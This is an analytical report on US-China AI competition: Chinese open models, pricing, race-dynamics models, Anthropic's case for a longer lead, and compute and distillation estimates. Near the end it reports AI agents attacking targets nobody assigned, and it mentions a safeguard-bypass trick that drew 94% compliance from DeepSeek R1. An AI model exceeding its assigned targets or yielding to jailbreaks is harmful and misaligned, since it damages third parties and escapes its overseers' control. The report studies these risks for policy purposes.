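Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots because it is cheap and compares well with leading American models, according to Luong. This is stronger evidence than downloads because a large company is using the model to serve its customers.

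Luong also quotes a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who roughly estimated that 80% of American startups build on Chinese base models. An investor sees many startups but not a representative sample. The 80% may also refer only to startups that use open models. If a quarter of startups use open models, that would mean only 20% of all startups use Chinese ones.

The price difference is easier to document. In January 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. These are blended prices, which assume three tokens of input for every token of output:

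- For GPT-5.2, input cost $1.75 and output $14, so the blended price was (3 × 1.75 + 14) ÷ 4 = $4.81.
- For Kimi K2.5, input cost $0.60 and output $3, so the blended price was (3 × 0.60 + 3) ÷ 4 = $1.20.

A customer who switches from GPT-5.2 to Kimi K2.5 may save less than three quarters of the bill, because models differ in how much text they produce. If Kimi K2.5 needed twice as many tokens for the same job, it would cost half as much as GPT-5.2 instead of a quarter. A company that runs the model itself also pays for chips and engineers.

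Some buyers have other reasons to pay more for American models. The US standards institute NIST found DeepSeek's open models easier to exploit in cyberattacks than comparable American ones. Chinese models may also avoid topics politically sensitive in China. Running a Chinese model on American computers keeps customers' data out of China but doesn't remove behaviour the developer trained into the weights.

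### Why downloads, visits and revenue disagree

China leads in downloads, but American models received 93% of worldwide visits to language model websites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that Luong cites. In December, ChatGPT's website had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million.

Both figures can be right because they cover different people. Downloads leave out most use of American models, because the leading ones are closed. Website visits leave out Airbnb's customers, who use Qwen without visiting Alibaba's site, and people who use phone apps, which are especially important in China.

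Revenue depends on price and on who gets paid. A customer using a billion tokens would pay $4,810 for GPT-5.2 or $1,200 for Kimi K2.5. If an American company hosts Kimi, its developer, Moonshot AI, may receive little or none of that $1,200. A Chinese developer could therefore have half the world's use but well under a fifth of the revenue.

Price explains only part of the gap, since four times Z.ai's revenue would still be only $420 million. OpenAI must also sell far more, and the website figures support this. Derivatives and products like Airbnb's are the best guide to influence on other developers. Revenue is a better guide to which companies can pay for their next model, although Alibaba and Google can also pay from their other businesses.

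### Do open models and factories reinforce each other?

Luong wrote *Two Loops* for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper argues that China's open models and its factories strengthen each other through two cycles:

1. Developers release open models. Others adapt them and share the results, which gives everyone better models to start from.
2. Factories, warehouses and robot makers use these cheap models. Their work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, and the data improve the models, which encourages more use.

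Small specialised models connect the two cycles. To find scratches on phone cases, a factory can take a small open model, train it on pictures from its own production line and run it on ordinary hardware. Luong concludes that American limits on chip exports, which mainly hinder the training of large models, do little to stop this.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies build on each other's models. ByteDance built its video captioning model on Qwen, and DeepSeek used Qwen for a smaller version of R1. But companies in any country can use open models, so Chinese companies aren't the only ones that benefit. According to Luong, Meta moved away from open releases partly because it worried that DeepSeek and others had used its Llama models to catch up. Chinese developers face the same risk from American companies that build on Qwen.

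The factory cycle has much weaker support. A downloaded model doesn't send data back to its developer, and a manufacturer has good reason to keep its production data from competitors. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". A factory may well improve its inspection software with its own pictures, but to strengthen Chinese AI in general, the data would have to reach other companies and help with other tasks. Luong gives no example where both happened.

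The scale is also uncertain. It can't be estimated from China's robot installations, because most robots need no AI and only about 30% of larger Chinese manufacturers used any AI in June 2026. The Guangdong factory's savings of $140,000 a year are small, and Luong doesn't say that the factory used an open model.

Driverless taxis are a useful test because they do collect data as they work. Waymo's cars drive more than twice as far each quarter as Apollo Go's, so if this kind of data gives a lasting advantage, the American company should benefit more. Luong argues that artificial data can't replace real-world data, but Baidu apparently thinks it can replace some of it. The Straits Times reports that Baidu's Apollo World system can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. That would be about 9 million kilometres a quarter, or roughly 25% of the distance Apollo Go's cars drive.

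Luong's point about chips holds despite these objections. Small models need less computing power, so export limits on the most advanced chips probably won't keep AI out of Chinese factories. The claim of a compounding advantage still needs evidence that factories using open models improve faster than similar factories without them, and that data from those using them make the next generation of models better.

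## Whether the measurements show a race

Two countries can have equally good AI models without racing each other. To get from "the figures are close" to "there is a race", several more things have to be true:

1. Both sides want the same thing and want to have it first.
2. Each side thinks the other is near enough to win and is trying to.
3. Each side minds losing enough to accept extra cost or danger to avoid it.
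4. Somebody acts on these beliefs by spending more, releasing a model sooner or checking it less.

Benchmark scores bear on only part of the second step, how near the other side is, so people who accept the same scores can disagree completely about the race. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, argues that American companies are racing and China isn't. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. Superintelligence means AI far beyond that.)

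### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple model of how competition can lead to disaster. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.
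- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the team's enmity. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too, but it can stop at 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2, while losing would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

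In general, the follower gains by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety and Δ is its advantage in capability. The leader prevents this by choosing:

safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
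| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A smaller gap between the teams makes the leader less careful, but the danger also depends on how much the teams mind losing. The same gap of 0.2 can mean no danger or an 80% chance of disaster, and if neither team minded losing, even a tie would be safe.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, it is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is always safest. But knowing both capabilities isn't always worse than knowing only one's own. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both.

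Secrecy has the opposite effect in a newer model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. Firms that interact repeatedly can each hold back on condition that the other does too, and presumably they need to see whether it has.

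Both models assume people respond to incentives in a calculating way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it.

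Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those with 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 players, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker, because being ahead made players significantly more careful only in some versions of the analysis, and only when both players had just chosen Safe.

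Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The players also saw exactly what their opponent had chosen, whereas a company can see that a competitor has released a model but usually not which tests it skipped. The copying effect still suggests that one side's visible carelessness can spread to the other.

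### Which inputs the measurements supply

| What the 2013 model needs | Whether the comparisons supply it |
|---|---|
| The gap between the first and second teams | Partly, in scores or months |
| The number of teams | Roughly, from lists of leading models |
| How much faster a team goes without precautions | No |
| How much each team minds losing | No |
| What each team knows about the others | No, although publishing the scores changes it |

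In the model, an advantage of 1 is exactly enough to offset the delay from complete safety, so converting a lead in months into an advantage requires knowing how many months complete safety would take. Most estimates for spring 2026 put the American lead at four to eight months. If complete safety would delay a company by ten months, that lead is an advantage of 0.4 to 0.8, and with an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would be between 0.8 and 1. If complete safety would take two years, the lead is an advantage of 0.17 to 0.33, and with the same enmity, safety would be between 0.33 and 0.67. Nobody knows which delay is closer to the truth, or whether complete safety is possible.

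The relevant gap in the model is also between the leader and the next team, whatever that team's country. If an American company leads and its closest competitor is another American company, a longer lead over China doesn't change the leader's safety level.

That result assumes every team has the same enmity, which is unrealistic. A simple extension gives each rival its own. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.5 to stop the American rival from overtaking, and to 0.3 to stop the Chinese one. The more distant rival can therefore have the bigger effect, but only if it minds losing much more than the nearer one does, and no benchmark measures how much a rival minds losing.

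### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in model capability. It proposes tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and military power.

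It also argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries are likely to feel more pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments may avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the contest Anthropic describes would go on indefinitely. But the behaviour Anthropic worries about is what people in this debate usually call race dynamics.

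Anthropic supports its concern with figures on Chinese practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's testing centre used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence of weak safeguards, but they don't show that competition weakened them, and Anthropic argues for that link without giving an example. A company with few safety staff and few customers asking for safeguards might have the same record without any American rivals.

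The 2013 model partly supports the reasoning. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the measures that lengthen the lead also double enmity to 1 by making the rival more hostile, safety stays at 0.4. Chip controls could plausibly have both effects. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back, so it would profit from the policy it recommends.

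Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who argues that China is slow to spread new technology, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding lists seven assumptions that Anthropic doesn't test. Two of them determine whether a lead of a few months matters at all:

- Transformative AI will arrive by 2028. Ding notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the date as 2026 or 2027 in January 2025.
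- Armies can put a new capability into use within weeks. Ding's research found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armed forces.

An eight-month gap could decide a war if Anthropic is right on both points, but it is close to a tie if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power. The revised date is weak evidence against Anthropic, because a forecast can slip by a year and still be roughly right. Ding's historical evidence is stronger, but it comes from technologies that couldn't help to improve or install themselves. On whether AI could do so, Ding relies mainly on an OpenAI project in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the results. The project shows that AI-written software needed human supervision at the time, but it is limited evidence for predicting how quickly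 whole economies will adapt.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites the 2013 model. But the passage ChinAI quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of a lead. It explains that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot compared with risk-taking. When teams know each other's capabilities, the model supports Anthropic's position. Ding's better objection is that tighter chip controls would make cooperation on safety harder, which is a point about enmity.

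### What people count as China catching up

Amodei has since argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the answer depends less on benchmarks than on a "but China" bundle of six supposed Chinese advantages. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three come after a model exists (commercialisation, diffusion and the use of open-weight models). People combine all six and conclude that China is winning, even though the six are different kinds of advantage and several are weak evidence of who can build the best model.

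China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and the main limit on Chinese AI is the supply of advanced chips and memory. More power can help China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace missing ones.

The argument about data has a similar weakness. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet. A large store of surveillance footage or chat messages is also little help in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model with specialised examples and practice tasks. Progress increasingly comes from this stage. Qian cites estimates that it used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026.

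Qian is right about the bundle but goes too far in describing China as "nowhere close" to catching up in general ability. A lag of several months is short by most standards, and it could matter a great deal if a government or company plans to use up its lead by slowing down. The later items in the bundle also matter to anyone mainly concerned with sales or influence abroad. But Qwen's popularity with American startups is not evidence of how soon Alibaba will match OpenAI's best model.

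Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further and blames the story of a race on people who benefit from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the fuller argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are competing with each other.

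*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its argument for looser copyright rules.

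These examples are convincing evidence that companies use the fear of China to get what they want, but much weaker evidence that the fear is unfounded, because people can profit from a true claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh needs evidence about China to show that the fear is unfounded.

The quoted conclusion is about a race to superintelligence and the lasting dominance it might bring. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is about leadership in a broad industry, so it neither contradicts that conclusion nor supports people who cite it as proof that China is racing to superintelligence.

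### Whether the countries want different things

One explanation for the disagreement is that the United States is trying to build the most capable systems while China is trying to use AI widely. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes versions of this view to several people, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line".

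Chinese government documents mostly emphasize using AI across the economy over building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The "AI Plus" policy sets targets for AI in industry, consumption and public services, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated by the publication Transformer, but doesn't commit to a method or date. The Chinese term for AGI can also be read as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a less ambitious goal than the English term.

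The Chinese government's actions, which are better evidence than its wording, also don't suggest that it is rushing towards AGI. It has made no concerted move to gather the country's scarce computing power in one place, which any serious state effort to build AGI at scale would probably require. A secret programme might not be visible, but it would still have to compete with China's companies for the same chips.

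The chief executives of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing their investment with that of American companies. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company with less money can still have the same goal. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying China with restricted American chips "huge, really huge", which suggests that Chinese companies would train larger models if they could.

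Researchers in China also disagree about how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead there. Zhu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, for example through a robot. A laboratory that agrees with them could be trying to reach AGI first while hardly appearing on language benchmarks.

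The American side isn't united either. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI chief, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Exporting chips and software to as many countries as possible is a plan to get American technology widely used. The clearest division is therefore between governments and companies, since developers in both countries want AGI and both governments also want sales and productivity.

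Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to put all their resources into computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, while China's factories and industrial data suit wide use of AI. If so, the two countries' goals differ partly because of China's shortages, and a better supply of chips could make Chinese strategy more like American strategy.

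Different goals wouldn't rule out race dynamics. A company that only wants to sell more office software may still release it before testing is complete because a foreign competitor has cut prices. The different-goals view is a good argument against one kind of race, in which two governments try to reach superintelligence first.

### Decisions that cite the rival

The most direct evidence of a race would be a decision about spending, release or safety that the people responsible explain by citing the other country, especially if they had been about to do something else. One American case from 2026 comes close to this.

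On 21 May President Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that the order could "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on concerns that a voluntary system could turn into compulsory licensing, slow American AI and hand China the lead.

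There are other explanations for the postponement. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several chief executives couldn't attend, but that wouldn't explain Trump's complaint about the text. China was probably one real reason among several.

The effect on policy was limited. On 2 June, 12 days later, the White House released a version of the order that allows the government to vet models for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window in the earlier draft. If the two periods cover the same thing, the government's time for checks fell by about two thirds, although it isn't clear how much of the change was due to China.

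Trump's reason is also hard to reconcile with the argument for a longer lead. Anthropic expects a comfortable lead to give democracies room to be careful, and the 2013 model predicts the same. Trump, however, cited the American lead as something that safety checks might endanger. He did so again on 13 September, a day after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Asked whether it should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but also warned against losing the American edge over China.

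Politicians can also cite a rival to justify a decision they have already made. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right. Given the timing, R1 can hardly have caused the decision, so Sacks's remark is evidence of how officials defend a policy rather than why they chose it.

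American restrictions on chip exports are the clearest reaction to China, since they were meant to slow it down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to combine support for companies pursuing AGI with measures to hold China back, beginning with the controls of October 2022. The controls are a good example of strategic rivalry, but restricting a competitor's supplies doesn't by itself make American developers less careful.

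Washington has loosened some of its export controls on chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. That reading is reasonable if the race is to build superintelligence first. It is less convincing if winning means making the world depend on American technology, because Sacks has argued for selling chips to China for that reason.

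The best evidence on China comes from studies of what its strategists and officials write. Zeng (2025) found that American success in AI had become a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists and had accelerated ambitious Chinese plans. The strategists also admired American leadership and mostly discussed catching up, not overtaking. These findings support the claim that China moves faster because of the United States, and they are consistent with the reason given in the 2017 plan, but they don't show that Chinese developers accept more danger.

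China's response to ChatGPT even went in the opposite direction, toward more regulation. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the chatbot's success raised fears in China of losing ground to the United States and of threats to the government's ideological control. China responded with a series of measures to regulate generative AI. A foreign rival's success can therefore lead a government to impose more rules on its own companies. These rules aimed at domestic stability, so they may do little to prevent the accidents that concern AI safety researchers, but they gave developers more requirements to meet before releasing a product.

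It is harder to establish how China reacted to the chip controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that they are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Anthropic replies that China's large programmes to build its own chip industry began years before the controls, and that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The early start shows that the controls didn't cause the original effort, but they may still have increased it. Huawei's low output doesn't show whether they did, because it measures results rather than effort.

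| Decision | Link to the rival | Made its own side faster or less careful? |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 AI plan | The plan cites other countries' strategies | Faster, probably |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Slowing China was the purpose | Not directly |
| China's rules after ChatGPT | Partly a reaction to an American product | No, more rules |
| Trump's postponed order, 2026 | Trump cites the lead over China | Less careful, for 12 days and perhaps longer |

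All four are decisions by governments, and none is a case of a developer shortening its tests because of a model from the other country. Anthropic doesn't give an example of this either, and Transformer's long list of American companies invoking China consists of lobbying, funding requests and public statements. A developer could easily hide such a decision, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

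### How belief in a race can create one

The 2013 model also helps explain why a false belief about China could be dangerous. Suppose an American company is ahead by 0.2 and considers a Chinese success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), while its Chinese rival hardly minds losing (an enmity of 0.2). The American company could take every precaution and still win. If it wrongly thinks the Chinese company's enmity is also 1, it will cut its safety to 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster. The benchmark gap is the same whether or not it makes this mistake. This example goes beyond the published model, in which both teams have the same enmity and know it.

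The Americans' mistaken belief can then become true. The Chinese company sees its American competitor rushing and concludes that the prize is worth more than it thought, or that an American victory would be a threat, so its enmity rises. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives this a little support, because players tended to respond to an Unsafe choice with one of their own.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race also raise the risk of war between the two countries. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. A government that believed both would have a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, by force if necessary. The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both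 assumptions, but weaker against someone who, like Anthropic, expects a continuing contest with no final victory.

Racing could also leave less time for research meant to make AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that testers need to find out what a model can do before its successor arrives, and that some safety methods work only while models' abilities stay within a certain range. Competition also draws people and computing power towards making models more capable. A country could therefore spend more on safety while the risks grow faster than its ability to manage them.

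The early stages of such a spiral are visible in diplomacy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Less travel gives researchers fewer chances to learn what the other side intends. In October 2026, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* reported that Trump had turned down cooperation on AI safety despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, while announcing a voluntary accord among six American companies.

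American language about a race may already be influencing the debate in China. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan came out around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant say that the wording made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand in Transformer, but it describes how a mistaken American belief in a race could help create one.

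## What the gap implies if one country slows down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack.

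Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would spend more time making each model safe.

The essay also sets a limit on how far democracies can go alone. They can slow down only by as much as they lead. Beyond that, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", in a passage that Qian quotes. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

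Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead was only about four to eight months in spring 2026. By his own rule, the United States couldn't gain even one year by itself. This explains why he combines pacing with measures to hold China back, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation.

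### Whether China's speed depends on America's

Amodei's rule is simple subtraction, and it works only if China keeps its speed when America slows. The word "unpaced" implies that it would. But even if nobody capped Chinese companies, they could still slow down if much of their progress comes from following American companies.

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and then takes two years to make one year's normal progress. If China makes two years of progress in that time, it finishes five months ahead. If it makes only 18 months of progress, the United States still leads by a month. The two would finish level if China slowed by just over a fifth.

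Anthropic itself gives reasons to expect some fall. Its May paper says Chinese companies have stayed close partly by getting around export controls and copying American models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtake it.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, instead uses the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to reduce wind resistance. The word covers several kinds of help to the follower.

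Ideas spread through publications, gossip and people changing jobs. Even the news that something is possible helps competitors, because they then know the effort is worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

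Distillation lets a follower train on another model's worked answers instead of borrowing only ideas. American developers increasingly teach models new skills by having them attempt hard problems many times and rewarding success, which takes a lot of computing power. A follower can collect the successful answers and train on them. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model.

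The technique is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over copying other developers' models without permission. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Training data also gets cheaper with age. ChinaTalk reports that frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers sell to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. A company that waits can spend the savings on something else.

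The last kind of help is American hardware. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes on AI risk, expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies obtain them in three ways:

- They buy them. Beijing told its companies to hold off on the H200 chips that Washington now lets Nvidia sell, so they have instead bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just below the American limits.
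- They smuggle them. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.
- They rent them in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. This is the largest source.

Chips would still help China if American companies developed models more slowly. There would be fewer new ideas and answers to copy, but the chips in Malaysia would run just as fast. A cap on American companies' compute could leave more chips for others to buy or rent, unless export controls stopped the sales. Slower American development would therefore reduce only some of what China gains from America.

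### The Institute for Progress estimate

The best-known attempt to measure this dependence comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk describes the calculation:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
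3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments suggests that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The remaining lead is 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI measured.

Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so the American advantage is four doublings and each is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. As a formula:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

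Distillation's 6.5 months equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

If the United States halved the compute its companies use, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to 9.75. The effect on the actual lead depends on how much distillation recovers. If it still recovers 6.5 months, the actual lead would be 3.25 months. If it recovers half of whatever lead compute provides, the actual lead would be about 4.9 months.

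| American compute | Ratio to China's | Lead from compute | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Quartered | 4 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |
| Cut to an eighth | 2 | 3.25 months | 0 | 1.6 months |

The last zero is an adjustment. Subtraction would put China 3.25 months ahead, but nobody can get ahead of a model by copying it.

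Recovering half seems more realistic than recovering a fixed amount, because there is less to learn from a model only slightly better than one's own. The outcome would be more favourable still if the water-skier comparison holds and copying takes about 6.5 months however large the compute gap is. Halving American compute then wouldn't shorten the lead at all. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* offers some support for this, observing that Chinese equivalents of new American models tend to arrive roughly four to six months later.

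Halving American compute would therefore reduce the lead by at most half, and possibly not at all. This supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead. But cutting compute to a quarter could eliminate the lead.

The table also shows only where the lead would eventually settle. Existing models would keep their abilities, so the lead would shrink gradually as companies trained new ones. Companies could soften the effect by moving chips from serving customers to research, so a cap on total compute might slow development by less than the table implies.

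A complete American stop is harder to analyse. On the IFP's figures, Chinese companies would need 13 months to reach today's American level with their own compute, and perhaps half that with distillation. They would then have nothing left to copy. If they could keep up their usual speed without copying, they would take the lead after six or seven months, as Amodei's rule predicts. If copying only brings forward progress that their own compute would have produced later, they wouldn't take the lead until the 13 months were over.

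### How solid the numbers are

The compute ratio could be much smaller than 16. Just Security, an online policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%, a ratio of 5.3. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and puts the ratio at 6 to 7 for 2027 under current conditions. These figures cover whole countries, while the IFP's covers leading companies, so they can all be right. The leading companies are the better comparison for frontier models, unless the Chinese government pools the country's chips.

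If the ratio were 6, though, the formula would give a compute lead of only 8.4 months, and distillation would explain about two months of China's progress instead of 6.5. Halving American compute would also shrink the lead more, because each doubling would account for a larger share of it. The lead would fall from 6.5 months to four, assuming distillation always recovers the same share.

The value of a doubling in compute is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats ten times the compute as worth one to two years of progress. At that rate, 16 times the compute would be worth 14 to 29 months, which would mean China is recovering far more than the IFP thinks.

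ChinaTalk's own adjustments also don't quite fit together. It adds about two months to the American lead for models that companies haven't released, and suspects that all forms of drafting together are worth more than 6.5 months. That implies a lead of more than 15 months without drafting, but ChinaTalk's summary says 13 to 14. The discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it shows how rough the estimates are.

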